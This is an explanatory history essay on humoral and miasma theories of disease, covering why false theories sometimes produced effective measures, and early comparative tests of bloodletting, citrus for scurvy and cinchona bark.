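# Miasma and humoral medicine: false theories behind interventions that worked

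## The two theories and the question they raise

Humoral medicine and miasma theory were the main explanations of illness in Europe from classical antiquity until the late nineteenth century. According to humoral medicine, health depends on the balance of four bodily fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. According to miasma theory, rotting organic matter poisons the air, and people fall ill from breathing this poisoned air, or miasma. Both theories are false, but people who believed them drained marshes and moved sewage away from houses, and some of what they did saved lives. Other measures based on the theories did nothing, and some did serious harm.

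The theories have been abandoned, but their mixed record still raises the question of how much an action's success shows about the theory that recommended it. Physicians mostly assumed that the connection was close. In October 1348, as the plague later named the Black Death spread through France, the Paris Medical Faculty wrote a report for King Philip on its causes and remedies. The faculty put the causes first, reasoning that nobody can prescribe a cure without knowing them. The later history of drains and sewers does not support that reasoning. It also poses a problem for scientific realism, the philosophical view that the success of a mature theory is good reason to think it at least approximately true.

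### The four humours

The best-known statement of the theory comes from *On the Nature of Man*, a Greek treatise of the late fifth century BC. It belongs to the Hippocratic Corpus, a collection of more than sixty medical works traditionally credited to the physician Hippocrates. In this account, a person is in perfect health when the four humours are in due proportion and thoroughly mixed, and in pain when there is too much or too little of one or when one separates from the rest. Fukushima points out in *The Emergence of Black Bile in Humoral Theory* that no other treatise in the Corpus lists these four. One lists blood, phlegm, bile and water, and several list only bile and phlegm. The list of four became canonical largely because Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman Empire, promoted *On the Nature of Man* as the authentic teaching of Hippocrates.

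The theory of the humours was based partly on observation. Sick people do bring up phlegm and bile, and the Hippocratic case histories record many instances. For example, Epicrates' wife vomited yellow, bilious matter on the fifteenth day of an illness, and black matter on another occasion. Physicians inferred what had gone wrong inside the body from what came out of it. They reasoned that if the body was trying to expel a fluid, they could help it do so, and Fukushima lists more than a dozen passages that recommend this.

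The Qatar Digital Library's *Galenic humoral pathology* lists the two qualities Galen gave each humour. Blood and yellow bile are both hot, but blood is moist and yellow bile is dry. Phlegm and black bile are both cold, and they differ in the same way, with phlegm the moist one. Scholars extended the scheme well beyond medicine. The University of Oxford's *The four humours* links blood with air, spring, childhood and a cheerful, sociable temperament, and yellow bile with fire. Physicians used the qualities to choose a treatment once they had a diagnosis. A patient who coughed up phlegm all winter had too much of a cold, wet humour, and so needed warming and drying. Physicians attempted this with diet, exercise, baths and drugs, and occasionally bloodletting.

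In humoral theory, illness depends on the individual. Digestion produces the humours, so a person's diet and way of life alter the mixture, and each person has their own mixture. Two people with the same fever might therefore need different treatment. The theory is less helpful for explaining why half a town falls ill in the same week.

### Bad air

Miasma theory could explain why many people in a town fell ill at once, since they all breathed the same air even if they ate different food. According to the theory, the poison came from marshes, refuse, sewage and corpses, and hot, damp weather made it worse by speeding up decay. This offered an explanation for why epidemics came in summer and settled on low ground and in crowded, airless quarters. Nursing Clio's *Miasma Theory*, a historian's primer, notes that a miasma did not have to smell, but the smell of decomposition warned that one was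 near. By the middle of the nineteenth century the theory had a chemical version, the zymotic theory, in which a non-living ferment, usually inhaled, transformed the blood. The belief that foul air caused most or even all disease prevailed among doctors for much of that century, and some people still held it in the next, as Halliday (2001) notes in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*.

The two theories fitted together well. Hippocratic medicine already held that surroundings act on the humours. *On Airs, Waters, and Places*, another treatise in the Corpus, says that the inhabitants of a city exposed to hot winds are phlegmatic, and that those who live in cold winds are prone to pleurisy and other acute diseases. The Paris report of 1348 describes the whole process, from the source of the corrupted air to its effect on the body. It says that a conjunction of three planets in March 1345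 drew corrupt vapours out of the earth and water, and that southerly winds mixed them into the air with more vapours from swamps, lakes and unburied bodies. According to the report, the corrupted air, once inhaled, reached the heart and rotted the moisture around it, and the resulting heat destroyed the life force.

Bad air explained why the epidemic had come, but everyone in Paris breathed it and not everyone would fall ill. The Paris Medical Faculty used the humours to explain the difference. It held that hot and moist bodies rot most easily, and that bodies clogged with evil humours were in greater danger because they had failed to expel their waste. People with dry bodies, well purged and sensibly fed, would succumb more slowly. Together the two theories were very hard to disprove, because constitution could account for both a survivor in a stinking street and a victim in a clean one.

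### Contagion, and believing all three

Contagion, the passing of a disease from one person to another directly or through objects, is also an old idea. *Contagion and the state in Europe* traces it to the ancient Egyptians and Jews, and cites the rules in Leviticus for isolating lepers. People long regarded smallpox, syphilis and plague as contagious. In its pure form, the theory conflicts with the other two over the source of disease, and so over what to do about it. A believer in contagion keeps the sick away from the healthy, and a humoral physician treats the patient. Someone who blames miasma cleans up the place, and may think quarantine useless because it cannot keep out bad air.

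In practice one physician could hold all three views without contradiction. Gentile da Foligno, an Italian physician and university teacher, did so in a letter of advice on the plague that he sent to the city of Pisa in 1348, edited by Di Segni in *Gentile da Foligno's Consilium contra pestilentiam and Its Hebrew Translation*. Gentile wrote that the immediate cause of death was a poisonous rot around the heart and lungs, and that the sick gave off a poisonous vapour that endangered those who lived near them or talked with them. This is contagion carried by air, and it removes most of the conflict between the views, because a sick body is one more source of bad air, which then disturbs the next body.

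Gentile's instructions drew on all of these ideas. Attendants should sprinkle the house with vinegar, burn scented herbs, let in the north wind, leave the sickroom often and wash their hands many times. The patient should lie in a bed high enough to put his head above those of the people standing around it. Gentile also gave rules of diet, prescribed two purges and briefly mentioned bloodletting. He wrote that the path to a remedy would be the same whether the rot began with the stars or with the state of the land and waters. On this point he was less demanding than his colleagues in Paris. He had noticed that a physician could be wrong about the remote cause of a disease and still give the same advice.

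### What is now known

In the last decades of the nineteenth century, germ theory replaced these ideas with the theory that specific microorganisms cause specific infectious diseases. Three of these diseases come up constantly in the history of miasma.

Cholera is an infection of the intestine by the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*. People catch it by swallowing the bacterium in food or water, and the WHO's *Cholera upsurge (2021-present)* lists faeces as a frequent source of the contamination. According to the cholera guidelines of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), it takes between a thousand and a hundred million bacteria to make a person ill, and a patient may then pass litres of infectious diarrhoea. Typhoid fever comes from another bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhi, which also enters by the mouth. Some people keep shedding it after they recover, according to *About Typhoid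 Fever and Paratyphoid Fever* from the CDC, the US public health agency, and sewage can carry it into drinking water. Malaria, by contrast, comes from a parasite, *Plasmodium*, which an infected *Anopheles* mosquito injects into the blood when it bites. The mosquito lays its eggs in standing water.

Nobody catches any of the three by breathing in the smell of decay. Some infections, including covid-19, do travel through the air, but the few people who say this proves the miasmatists right are mistaken. Covid-19 is caused by a virus from another person's airways, whereas a miasma was a poison that could arise from a heap of refuse with no sick person nearby.

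### A cesspool beside a well

Suppose a house has a well in the yard and, a few steps away, a cesspool, a pit for the household's excrement. The pit stinks, and its contents seep through the soil into the well. Someone in the house then comes down with cholera. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, mentions cesspools leaking into drinking water in connection with the most famous cholera outbreak, the one around London's Broad Street pump in 1854.

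According to miasma theory, the family should get rid of the smell. If they dig out the pit and build a new one far from the house, both the air and the water improve, so the advice works even though nobody was thinking about the water. If they instead do as Gentile advised and fill the house with vinegar and burning herbs, the smell goes, but bacteria keep seeping into the well and the family keeps drinking them.

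A believer in miasma could fairly object that perfume only hides the poison, since the theory allowed for miasmas without a smell. But suppose the family replaced the herbs with large windows and a strong draught, which really would carry the vapours away. According to the theory, it would then be about as safe as the family that moved its cesspool, but its water would be as dangerous as before.

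The stench in this example is a proxy, meaning something that does not cause a disease but tends to be found where the cause is. Acting on a proxy protects people only if it also reaches the cause. Moving the pit does this, but airing the house only removes the smell. Emptying the pit into a stream removes the smell too, but passes the danger to people who drink downstream. These cases cannot be distinguished by smell alone. When cholera struck Providence, Rhode Island, in 1854, a local physician linked the two worst clusters of deaths to a polluted canal and a group of filthy hog pens, according to Nursing Clio. Both stank, and the theory gave no reason to suspect the canal more than the hog pens.

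Most experience fits both theories, so it can't show which is right. Foul air and foul water usually occur together, so both theories predict more cholera in a street full of cesspools. Deciding between them requires a discriminating test, meaning an observation for which rival theories predict different results. The yard with the well allows four cases.

| What the family does | Air | Water | Miasma theory predicts | Germ theory predicts |
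|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | foul | foul | cholera | cholera |
| Moves the cesspool far away | clean | clean | no cholera | no cholera |
| Airs the house, keeps the cesspool and well | clean | foul | no cholera | cholera |
| Keeps the cesspool, pipes in clean water | foul | clean | cholera | no cholera |

Only the last two rows discriminate. The second row, the one where the sanitary measure succeeds, is no help at all, and a thousand successes of that sort would leave the two theories exactly where they started. (The predictions are of risk, of course. Plenty of people drink bad water and stay well.)

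Real theories also make less definite predictions than the ones in the table. The miasmatists of the 1850s accepted many causes of cholera at once, and Tulodziecki stresses that they had no objection in principle to water as one of them. Many doctors granted that polluted water made cholera worse, but thought it only prepared the body for something in the atmosphere. With that addition, miasma theory is compatible with a good deal of illness in the third row. A test distinguishes between theories only to the extent that the people on each side have committed themselves to a result beforehand.

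The example also shows the difference between three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a theory is true, whether the action it recommends works, and whether anyone has measured that it works. The family that moved its cesspool acted on a false theory, but the action worked. People with a true theory can just as easily take an action that fails. A family that knows all about bacteria may dig a new well in the same soaked ground and fall ill.

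If the family moves the pit and stays healthy for a year, they will probably credit the move, but cholera may not have come to their street that year. To find out whether the move helped, someone would have to compare the number of sick people in many households that moved their cesspools with the number in similar households that did not. Even then, a good result would show only that moving cesspools prevents cholera, not why it does.

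Gentile told the Pisans that, with God's help and these remedies, attendants could safely look after the sick. He caught the plague and died in Foligno the same year. Neither his death nor a single attendant's survival could show whether the vinegar worked. That would have required comparing attendants who followed the advice with others, equally exposed, who did not.

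## Humoral medicine to 1800: why experience did not refute it

Gentile da Foligno died of a disease that killed most of the people who caught it, but in ordinary practice most patients got better. The same fevers, coughs and fluxes came round every year in any European town, and a physician might treat thousands of patients in a career. Physicians went on bleeding feverish patients for some two thousand years, even though it seems that so much experience should have exposed the treatments that did nothing, and certainly those that did harm.

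### A fever in August

A man of twenty-five falls ill in August. He shivers, burns for several hours, sweats and feels better, and two days later the fit returns. His physician would call this a tertian fever because the Romans counted inclusively, which makes the day of the next fit the third. The Hippocratic text *On the Nature of Man* attributes most fevers to bile and distinguishes them by how often the fits return. Galen gave each type its own humour: phlegm for daily fits, yellow bile for tertian fevers, and black bile for quartan fevers, whose fits come 72 hours apart. He built much of his medicine on Hippocratic texts, and commentaries on them form a large part of his surviving work, according to Explore Galen's *Greek Medicine before Galen*.

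The timing of the fits already pointed to yellow bile, and the physician would look for other signs that fit. He felt the pulse at the wrist, where a fast, hard beat meant heat. He held a flask of urine to the light and took a thin, fiery liquid as a sign of bile. He also considered the season and the patient's temperament. *On the Nature of Man* describes yellow bile as dominant in summer, and this patient was young, lean and quick to anger, so by the theory he already had plenty of it. If a sign did not fit, the physician could diagnose a mixture of humours.

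Yellow bile was hot and dry, so the treatment had to cool and moisten. The man would get rest, water and thin barley gruel, with no wine or meat. If the fever continued, the physician gave a purge to draw off the excess bile. Hippocratic writers had observed that people overflowing with yellow bile burned and lost their strength, and felt relief once the bile came out. The physician then bled the man by tying his arm, opening a vein at the elbow and letting the blood run into a bowl. He took more from a strong young man than from a frail old one. Galen recommended bleeding for many fevers, sometimes until the patient fainted.

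John Woodall, an English surgeon of the early seventeenth century, left instructions for treating scurvy at sea, which *Ancient Methods of Treatment* (1906) reprinted. The ship's surgeon should start with a mild enema. The next day, he should open a vein if the patient was strong. The day after that, if the man was swollen and could bear it, the surgeon should give him purging pills and food he could take from a spoon. Woodall warned against taking too much blood at once, especially from men who were short of good food.

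### What the physician could see

A patient with tertian fever would probably recover with or without purging and bleeding. Humoral physicians knew that many illnesses end by themselves. They called the turning point the crisis, and thought that the body was then expelling the bad humour. This made treatment look more reasonable, because it seemed to help the body do so. When a patient recovered, physicians could not tell whether the treatment had helped.

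Treatments also look more effective than they are because people send for a doctor when they feel worst, and an illness that fluctuates will usually be milder soon afterwards, whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A tertian fever is an extreme case, because a patient seen at the height of a fit will be better by evening under any treatment. Gout and headaches also ease without being cured. *Comparison of veterinary drugs and veterinary homeopathy* describes the natural inclination of doctors and vets to credit an improvement to whatever treatment came before it. Its examples of treatments that gained an undeserved reputation in this way include bloodletting, hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart disease, and radical mastectomy, so doctors can make this mistake without holding a false theory of the body.

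Bloodletting also had obvious effects. It cooled the skin, softened the pulse and made restless patients lie still. A physician who blamed the illness on heat and excess fluid would take these as signs that the treatment was working. *The Open Body Closed*, a study of nineteenth-century Swedish provincial doctors, argues that they bled patients more to clear blockages and get the fluids moving than to restore a balance of humours, and that bloodletting was effective by this standard. In the older practice too, the theory defined what counted as a good result, so a treatment could produce that result every time without helping anyone live longer.

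To find out whether bleeding helped patients live longer, a physician needed to compare them with similar people who had not been bled, and he rarely met any. People who never sent for a physician were mostly poorer or less ill than those who did, and withholding a treatment he thought necessary would have seemed cruel. In *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, Hughes mentions one exception, a simple trial of bloodletting by Rhazes, a tenth-century Persian physician, in patients with suspected meningitis. Rhazes bled one group, left another unbled, and concluded that bleeding saved lives. So even a comparison could give an answer that now looks wrong, if the groups were small or differed to begin with.

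Fitting the treatment to the individual was the most comfortable protection against refutation. If our patient died after a bleeding, his physician could decide that he had bled him too late or too little, or had misjudged his strength. Woodall's warning supplied an excuse in advance, because a sailor with scurvy is nearly always short of good food. Unlike an instruction to take ten ounces of blood, an instruction to take the right amount cannot fail if physicians judge the right amount by the result. Individual treatment can still be tested, by letting a physician treat a hundred patients as he sees fit and comparing them with a hundred he leaves alone. But that tests the physician's whole practice, and few physicians had any reason to want such a test.

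Patients also passed remedies on. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* models people as copying whatever treatments they see in use. A useless remedy leaves its user ill for longer, so more people see it in use, and this can outweigh disappointed users giving it up sooner. The model suits a village cure for snakebite better than bloodletting, which students learned from books and teachers, but it shows that a treatment can become common without anyone being deceived about its results.

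### Twenty patients

Even an honest physician who kept records and had no theory to defend would have found it hard to see the harm. Imagine a fever from which 80% of patients recover if nobody treats them and 75% recover if a physician bleeds them. The rest die. (The figures are invented, but an effect of this size is plausible for a treatment that weakens people without usually killing them.)

A physician who bleeds twenty such patients can expect fifteen to recover, compared with sixteen if he had left them all alone. Chance commonly moves the total by two in either direction, so about 41% of the time he will see sixteen or more of the patients he bled recover. If a colleague treats twenty such patients without bleeding any, the physician who bleeds will see at least as many recoveries a little over four times in ten.

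How many patients would settle it? The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the chosen significance and power. That means about 1,100 patients bled and another 1,100 not bled. A physician who saw fifty cases of this fever a year would need 44 years.

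Of 1,100 bled patients, 275 would die instead of 220, so bleeding would cause one death in five. But no one could tell those 55 people from the other 220 who died, because all of them had a dangerous fever and would appear to have died of it.

A bigger effect is far easier to detect. If bleeding cut recoveries from 80% to 60%, about eighty patients in each group would be enough to show it. Physicians did learn about some large effects from experience, for instance that a person can bleed to death, but they could not detect a moderate harm this way when many patients recovered naturally.

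The calculation also assumes that the two groups are alike, but in practice they would have differed. Woodall's rule was to bleed the patient if he was strong. A surgeon who followed it and then compared the men he had bled with those he had not would be comparing strong men with weak ones, so bleeding could appear to help even if it did harm. The best-known attempts to count the results of bloodletting came only in the nineteenth century.

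### Remedies that worked

Some humoral advice was good. Rest and a light diet did no harm to most people with fevers, and thin barley gruel gave them water and a little energy when they could keep nothing else down. Under the theory, these treatments came before anything more drastic, so a patient who recovered on gruel alone was not purged.

Medieval healers also had some mixtures that kill bacteria. Bald's Leechbook, a tenth-century English medical manuscript, contains a salve for a lump in the eye, probably a stye. It is made from garlic, a related plant (onion or leek), wine and ox gall, left to stand for nine days. In 2015 microbiologists reported that their reconstruction killed *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of styes, growing as a biofilm, a community of bacteria inside a protective layer that resists many antibiotics. Furner-Pardoe, Anonye and colleagues later tested 75 batches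 on biofilms in artificial wounds (*Anti-biofilm efficacy of a medieval treatment for bacterial infection*, 2020), and 62 of the batches reduced the number of living bacteria more than a thousandfold. Garlic alone accounted for nearly all of the salve's effect on free-floating bacteria, but no single ingredient killed bacteria in the biofilm, and leaving out any of the four made the mixture less effective against it. The salve did not reliably kill biofilms of every species tested.

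Orababa, Furner-Pardoe and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the mechanism of action of a historical antimicrobial* that the salve damages bacterial membranes, and saw signs of damage to bacterial DNA. Bacteria in the laboratory quickly evolved resistance to standard antibiotics, but not to the salve. In tests reported in *The safety profile of Bald's eyesalve for the treatment of bacterial infections*, the salve caused slight irritation to cows' corneas, which passed within ten minutes, and no visible inflammation in mouse wounds.

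None of this shows that the salve cured anyone in the tenth century. Styes usually clear up by themselves, so its first users, like the physician with his fever patients, could not easily tell whether the treatment had worked. It is also weak evidence for medieval medicine in general, because the Leechbook has hundreds of recipes and the researchers had reason to pick a promising one. How anyone arrived at this combination is unknown, and the theory of humours does not obviously lead to it.

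Cinchona bark is a much better case of a remedy that people could see working. The bark, from Andean trees, contains quinine, which kills the malaria parasite in the blood. Jesuit missionaries helped to bring it to Europe in the seventeenth century, and many Protestants distrusted it for that reason. *Francesco Torti (1658-1741) and his description on the therapeutic use of quinine* (Artico, Costi and colleagues, 2026) describes physicians' medical objection. Humoral treatment was supposed to remove harmful matter from the body. The bark stopped the fits without making the patient vomit, bleed or expel anything else, so in theory the bad humour was still there.

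Francesco Torti, a physician in Modena, published a book in 1712 on treating dangerous fevers with the bark. He advised giving it between fits, and he drew a tree of fevers that sorted them by their timing and by whether the bark cured them. Intermittent fevers mostly responded, and continuous fevers mostly did not. A physician could observe the timing of the fits before giving any bark. If Torti had sorted fevers only by whether the bark cured them, his tree could have become one more way to excuse failures, since any fever that resisted the bark could be called the wrong kind.

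That regular timing made malaria unusually easy to learn from. If a man has had a fit every other day for two weeks, everyone knows when the next is due, and his earlier fits can be compared with what happens after treatment. In the 1770s the Edinburgh physician Francis Home used this to work out when to give the bark, and the effect was large enough for just fourteen patients to provide useful evidence. According to the James Lind Library's *Four early clinical studies to assess the effects of Peruvian bark*, eight patients took it shortly before an expected fit. None of them escaped that fit, and only three escaped the one after. The other six took it just after a fit, and none had another.

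Physicians kept humoral theory after they adopted the bark. Artico and colleagues describe them using the bark alongside the older theories and gradually adjusting the theories to accommodate it. A remedy that works but fits a theory badly counts against the theory, but physicians still needed some way to explain all the other diseases, for which they had no comparable remedy.

### Lind's twelve sailors

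Scurvy shows the opposite problem, in which people kept losing a remedy that plainly worked. The disease comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body cannot make. After some months without fresh food, the gums rot, spots appear on the skin and the legs give way. Scurvy killed at least 380 of the 510 men on one ship of Lord Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s, according to Ulrich Tröhler's 2003 history for the James Lind Library.

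Sailors had long known a cure. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* describes four ships that left England for the East in 1600. On three of them, 105 men died of scurvy. The crew of the fourth had lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, and they had to do all the unloading when the fleet arrived. Woodall, the surgeon who bled men for scurvy, praised lemon juice as the most precious help ever discovered against it and saw no conflict between the two treatments.

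James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, put six remedies side by side. As Lind, in *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, describes it, on 20 May 1747 he took twelve sailors with scurvy aboard HMS *Salisbury*, their cases as similar as he could manage. They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same basic diet, and each pair got a different treatment every day:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| A quart of cider | Some improvement after two weeks |
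| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Sea water | No remarkable change |
| Two oranges and a lemon | One man fit for duty in six days, the other nursing the rest |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with a tamarind drink | No remarkable change |

The fruit worked better than every other treatment, even though it ran out after six days. Lind also compared the patients whose treatments had failed with others who had taken little more than a mild laxative or a chest remedy, and saw no difference.

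Two men per treatment is very few compared with the 1,100 required by the earlier calculation. But scurvy does not clear up at sea while the diet stays the same, so almost any recovery stands out. The small sample matters more for the cider, whose second place may have been luck. Based on Hughes's measurement of a modern cider, a quart contains less than 4 milligrams of vitamin C, while even the lowest estimates of a protective dose start at 5. The trial was not perfectly fair either, since Lind gave the sea water to two of the worst cases. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*, reports that some historians doubt the trial took place, because the patients do not appear on the ship's sick list.

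In *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), Lind traced scurvy to blocked perspiration. In his account, cold, damp air stopped the skin from discharging the body's waste fluid, which then built up and impaired digestion. He considered moisture the main predisposing cause and poor food a contributing one, but he did not conclude that scurvy came from a lack of something in fruit. His theory no longer needed four humours, but it still explained the disease as an excess of fluid that the body had failed to expel.

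The theory also fitted what sailors saw. Ships were wet, and men with scurvy recovered on shore, where the air was drier. Lind put a change of air first in the treatment, together with fresh greens. Dry land was a proxy for the vegetables available there, as stench was for sewage.

So the trial, which now looks like the most important part of the book, takes up four of its 450 pages and has no heading of its own. Milne says that Lind never clearly calls citrus juice a cure, which is a little unfair, since Lind wrote that oranges and lemons "were the most effectual remedies for this distemper at sea". But he also recommended many other things. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that knowing about vitamin C makes the trial seem more decisive than it can have seemed to Lind, who was baffled by the disease. If scurvy has many causes, other remedies may still be needed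 besides the best of the six.

### How the cure got lost

Fresh fruit rots on a long voyage, so Lind recommended a concentrate called rob. The surgeon heated strained juice in a basin over nearly boiling water for several hours, until it was as thick as syrup, and bottled it. Lind promised that it would stay good for years. His theory gave him no reason to worry about the heat, but both heat and storage destroy vitamin C.

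Hughes followed the recipe and measured the result. Half of the vitamin C was gone by the end of the heating, and 87% was gone after 28 days in the bottle. By Hughes's figures, a tablespoonful of month-old rob still held about 9 milligrams, enough to protect a man, so accounts such as Milne's, which describe the rob as having practically none, are too strong for the first month. But voyages lasted many months and the loss continued. Lind's bottled gooseberries had no vitamin C left after five weeks. Commercial pickled onions had none either, though Lind had suggested pickled onions for when the fresh ones ran out. A reply to Hughes, *James Lind and the prevention of scurvy*, points out that Lind himself used fresh fruit, which ships could buy wherever it grew. That is fair, but it doesn't justify recommending the preserved versions, which Lind could have tried on a few patients first.

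The rob then damaged the reputation of lemons. James Cook took some on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, and had a low opinion of it. He preferred wort, an infusion of malt, which was cheap and kept well. Cook lost hardly anyone to disease, and his praise of wort greatly influenced the Navy. But he also collected fresh vegetables at every landfall, and because the crew got everything at once, nobody could tell from the voyage which part had worked. Tröhler credits the vegetables and Cook's leadership for the result.

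Figures from ships and fleets changed the Navy's mind. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed to Madras in 23 weeks with a daily issue of lemon juice and no scurvy, and the next year the Admiralty approved a general issue. Chick reports 1,457 admissions for scurvy at the naval hospital at Haslar in 1780, and two in the years from 1806 to 1810. Tröhler thinks the forty-two-year delay was less foolish than it looks. The Navy's medical board kept receiving proposals about scurvy, and Lind's own list included remedies that did not work.

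The Navy now had a cure but still no correct explanation for why it worked. Around 1860 it switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which were cheaper. People already called the juice of both "lime juice". The BBC's *James Lind* attributes the switch partly to a belief that the acid cured scurvy. Lind's trial had provided evidence against that belief, since neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone, but nobody seems to have drawn the conclusion.

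Steamships had made voyages shorter, so for some years little went wrong. Then in 1875 an Arctic expedition under George Nares, well supplied with lime juice, came down with scurvy by the end of its first winter. An earlier expedition, in the *Investigator*, had carried lemon juice and gone through two hard years in the Arctic with very little scurvy. An official inquiry into the Nares expedition reached no satisfactory conclusion, and over the following decades many people stopped trusting the juice altogether.

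Other theories filled the gap, including one that scurvy was poisoning by tainted meat. An expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s provided evidence for it. Men who ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed well, while men who lived on tinned and salted meat got scurvy despite a daily ration of lime juice. Poisonous old meat would explain this, but so would a little vitamin C in the fresh meat and none in the preserved lime juice. The British Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 chose their provisions by the tainted-meat theory, and Chick had little doubt that Captain Scott and his companions were suffering from scurvy when they died.

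With a theory that identified the vitamin, the Navy would have known which changes to the remedy were safe. Concentrating the juice carefully was safe, but boiling it for hours was not. Augustine Courtauld spent seven months alone in Greenland in 1930 and 1931 with a daily spoonful of carefully concentrated lemon juice as his only source of vitamin C, and stayed healthy. Without such a theory, the Navy could only find out whether limes would work in place of lemons by testing them, and nobody did so properly for more than half a century. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (Chick and Smith, 1918) found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey in the study developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice, and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice.

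## Counting patients: the testing of bloodletting, 1793 to 1860

Yellow fever, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, reached Philadelphia, then the capital of the United States, in July 1793. North, a professor of medicine, cites grave counts of at least 4,044 deaths in about a hundred days. In 1792, 1,165 people had died there of all causes, according to *Instant Histories and Memoirs* (2020). With so many deaths, a treatment that made much difference should have been easier to recognise than it was in ordinary fevers.

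### Rush in Philadelphia

Benjamin Rush, the best-known physician in the country, stayed in the city when many others fled. In *An account of the bilious remitting yellow fever* (1794), he openly describes his early failures. He tried gentle purges, cinchona bark, wine, blisters and blankets dipped in warm vinegar. Three of thirteen patients recovered, and he thought they would have recovered sooner without his treatment. On a colleague's advice, he then threw buckets of cold water over his patients and gave them more bark, and three out of four died.

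Rush then reread an old manuscript by John Mitchell about yellow fever in Virginia. Mitchell blamed the disease on a putrid miasma that fermented with the bile and other humours in the belly, and he advised purging even patients whose pulse was almost gone. Rush began giving large doses of calomel, a compound of mercury, with jalap, a plant laxative. Four of the first five patients recovered. He soon added bleeding, although he had just seen two patients die, apparently because someone had bled them without his knowledge.

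Rush's reason for bleeding had little to do with humours. According to North, he had decided by 1789 that there was only one fever, caused by convulsive action of the blood vessels, and that losing blood calmed them. He took 70 or 80 ounces from many patients over five days, the larger amount being nearly half the blood in an adult. He also believed that a person contains 25 pounds of blood, about twice the true amount, and recommended removing up to 80% of that, which is more than anyone has at one time.

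On 10 September Rush thanked God in his notebook that he had lost none of the hundred patients he had visited or prescribed for that day. But this count would have missed a patient who saw him on the tenth and died on the fourteenth. Many of the hundred probably had something milder than yellow fever, since he had told people in print to start the powders at the first headache or chill. He also claimed never to have lost a patient he had bled seven times. But those patients had already survived six bleedings, and because yellow fever usually kills within days, most of the patients who were going to die did so before a seventh. Epidemiologists now call this error immortal time bias.

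Rush's rival Adam Kuhn insisted that deaths were most common among patients who had been heavily bled and purged. In 1797 the journalist William Cobbett used the bills of mortality, the published lists of deaths, to show that deaths had risen after Rush introduced his remedies. Rush sued for libel and won $5,000, later reduced to $4,250.

Cobbett's argument was weak, even though he was probably right about the bleeding. The epidemic was still spreading in September, so deaths would have risen under any treatment. Rush could have used the same reasoning to claim credit when they fell in the autumn. The bills also listed the dead, but not how many people had been ill or who had treated them. In 1966 the historian Chris Holmes traced as many of Rush's patients as possible by name, and estimated that 46% had died. That is high, but between 10% and 60% of patients die in yellow fever epidemics,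 so the estimate does not show whether the bleeding did harm either.

Other physicians were treating patients more gently in the same weeks, but Rush, who called his success "the triumph of a principle in medicine", did not compare his results with theirs. *Experiment versus Authority* (Thomas, 1969) contrasts him with Lind, who ran an experiment because he did not know how to treat scurvy. Thomas concedes that a ship at sea is easier to control than a panicked city. Still, Rush had abandoned several treatments after a handful of deaths, and he stopped looking for failures only once he had a treatment he believed in.

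### Soldiers taken in turn

Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, who had been an army surgeon in the Peninsular War, ended his 1816 Edinburgh medical thesis with the kind of comparison that Rush never made. He wrote that he and two other surgeons had taken turns admitting 366 sick soldiers, so that each treated a third of them, with the same care and comforts as far as possible. Hamilton and a Mr Anderson bled none of their patients. Hamilton lost four and Anderson two, while the third surgeon, who did bleed patients, lost 35.

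That is a death rate of about 29% with bleeding and 2.5% without. Chance could not plausibly produce such a gap, and admitting patients to each surgeon in turn would have stopped the surgeons from choosing stronger men for bleeding, which Woodall's rule for scurvy required. But only one surgeon bled his patients, so they might have died of something else he did.

It is also doubtful whether the trial took place. Hamilton's biographer, Lisa Rosner, calls it almost certainly a fabrication. His very detailed diaries never mention it, and he habitually deceived women and creditors. The James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* finds no strong reason to doubt him, noting that he kept careful records of every patient and received a public commendation for running his hospitals well.

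Hamilton's record-keeping is a poor defence of the thesis, because a man who wrote everything down would surely have recorded the trial too. The size of the effect is also suspicious. If bleeding killed a quarter of feverish soldiers, army surgeons would have had a good chance of noticing without a trial. The thesis is therefore weak evidence about bleeding. But even if Hamilton invented the trial, the thesis shows that by 1816 he knew what a fair test looked like and expected one to impress his examiners.

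### Louis and the numerical method

In Paris the leading advocate of bleeding was François Broussais, who taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ and covered the skin over that organ with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833 alone, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. Pierre Louis doubted Broussais's theory after years of recording cases and performing autopsies at the hospital of La Charité. He grouped similar patients and counted what happened to them, an approach he called the numerical method. The English statistician William Farr later studied this method in Paris.

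Louis selected 77 pneumonia patients who had been in perfect health before the illness. He published the results in 1828 and expanded them into a book in 1835. All 77 had been bled, 41 starting in the first four days of the illness and 36 starting between the fifth day and the ninth. The early group were ill for three days less on average. But 18 of the 41 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 (25%), according to the short biography *Pierre Charles Alexandre Louis*. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

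Louis could test the belief that prompt bleeding saves lives, and his figures did not support it. He could not find out whether bleeding was better than nothing, because he had no unbled patients. If bleeding killed one patient in ten no matter when it was done, patients bled early and late would have suffered equally, and comparing them would not have revealed the harm.

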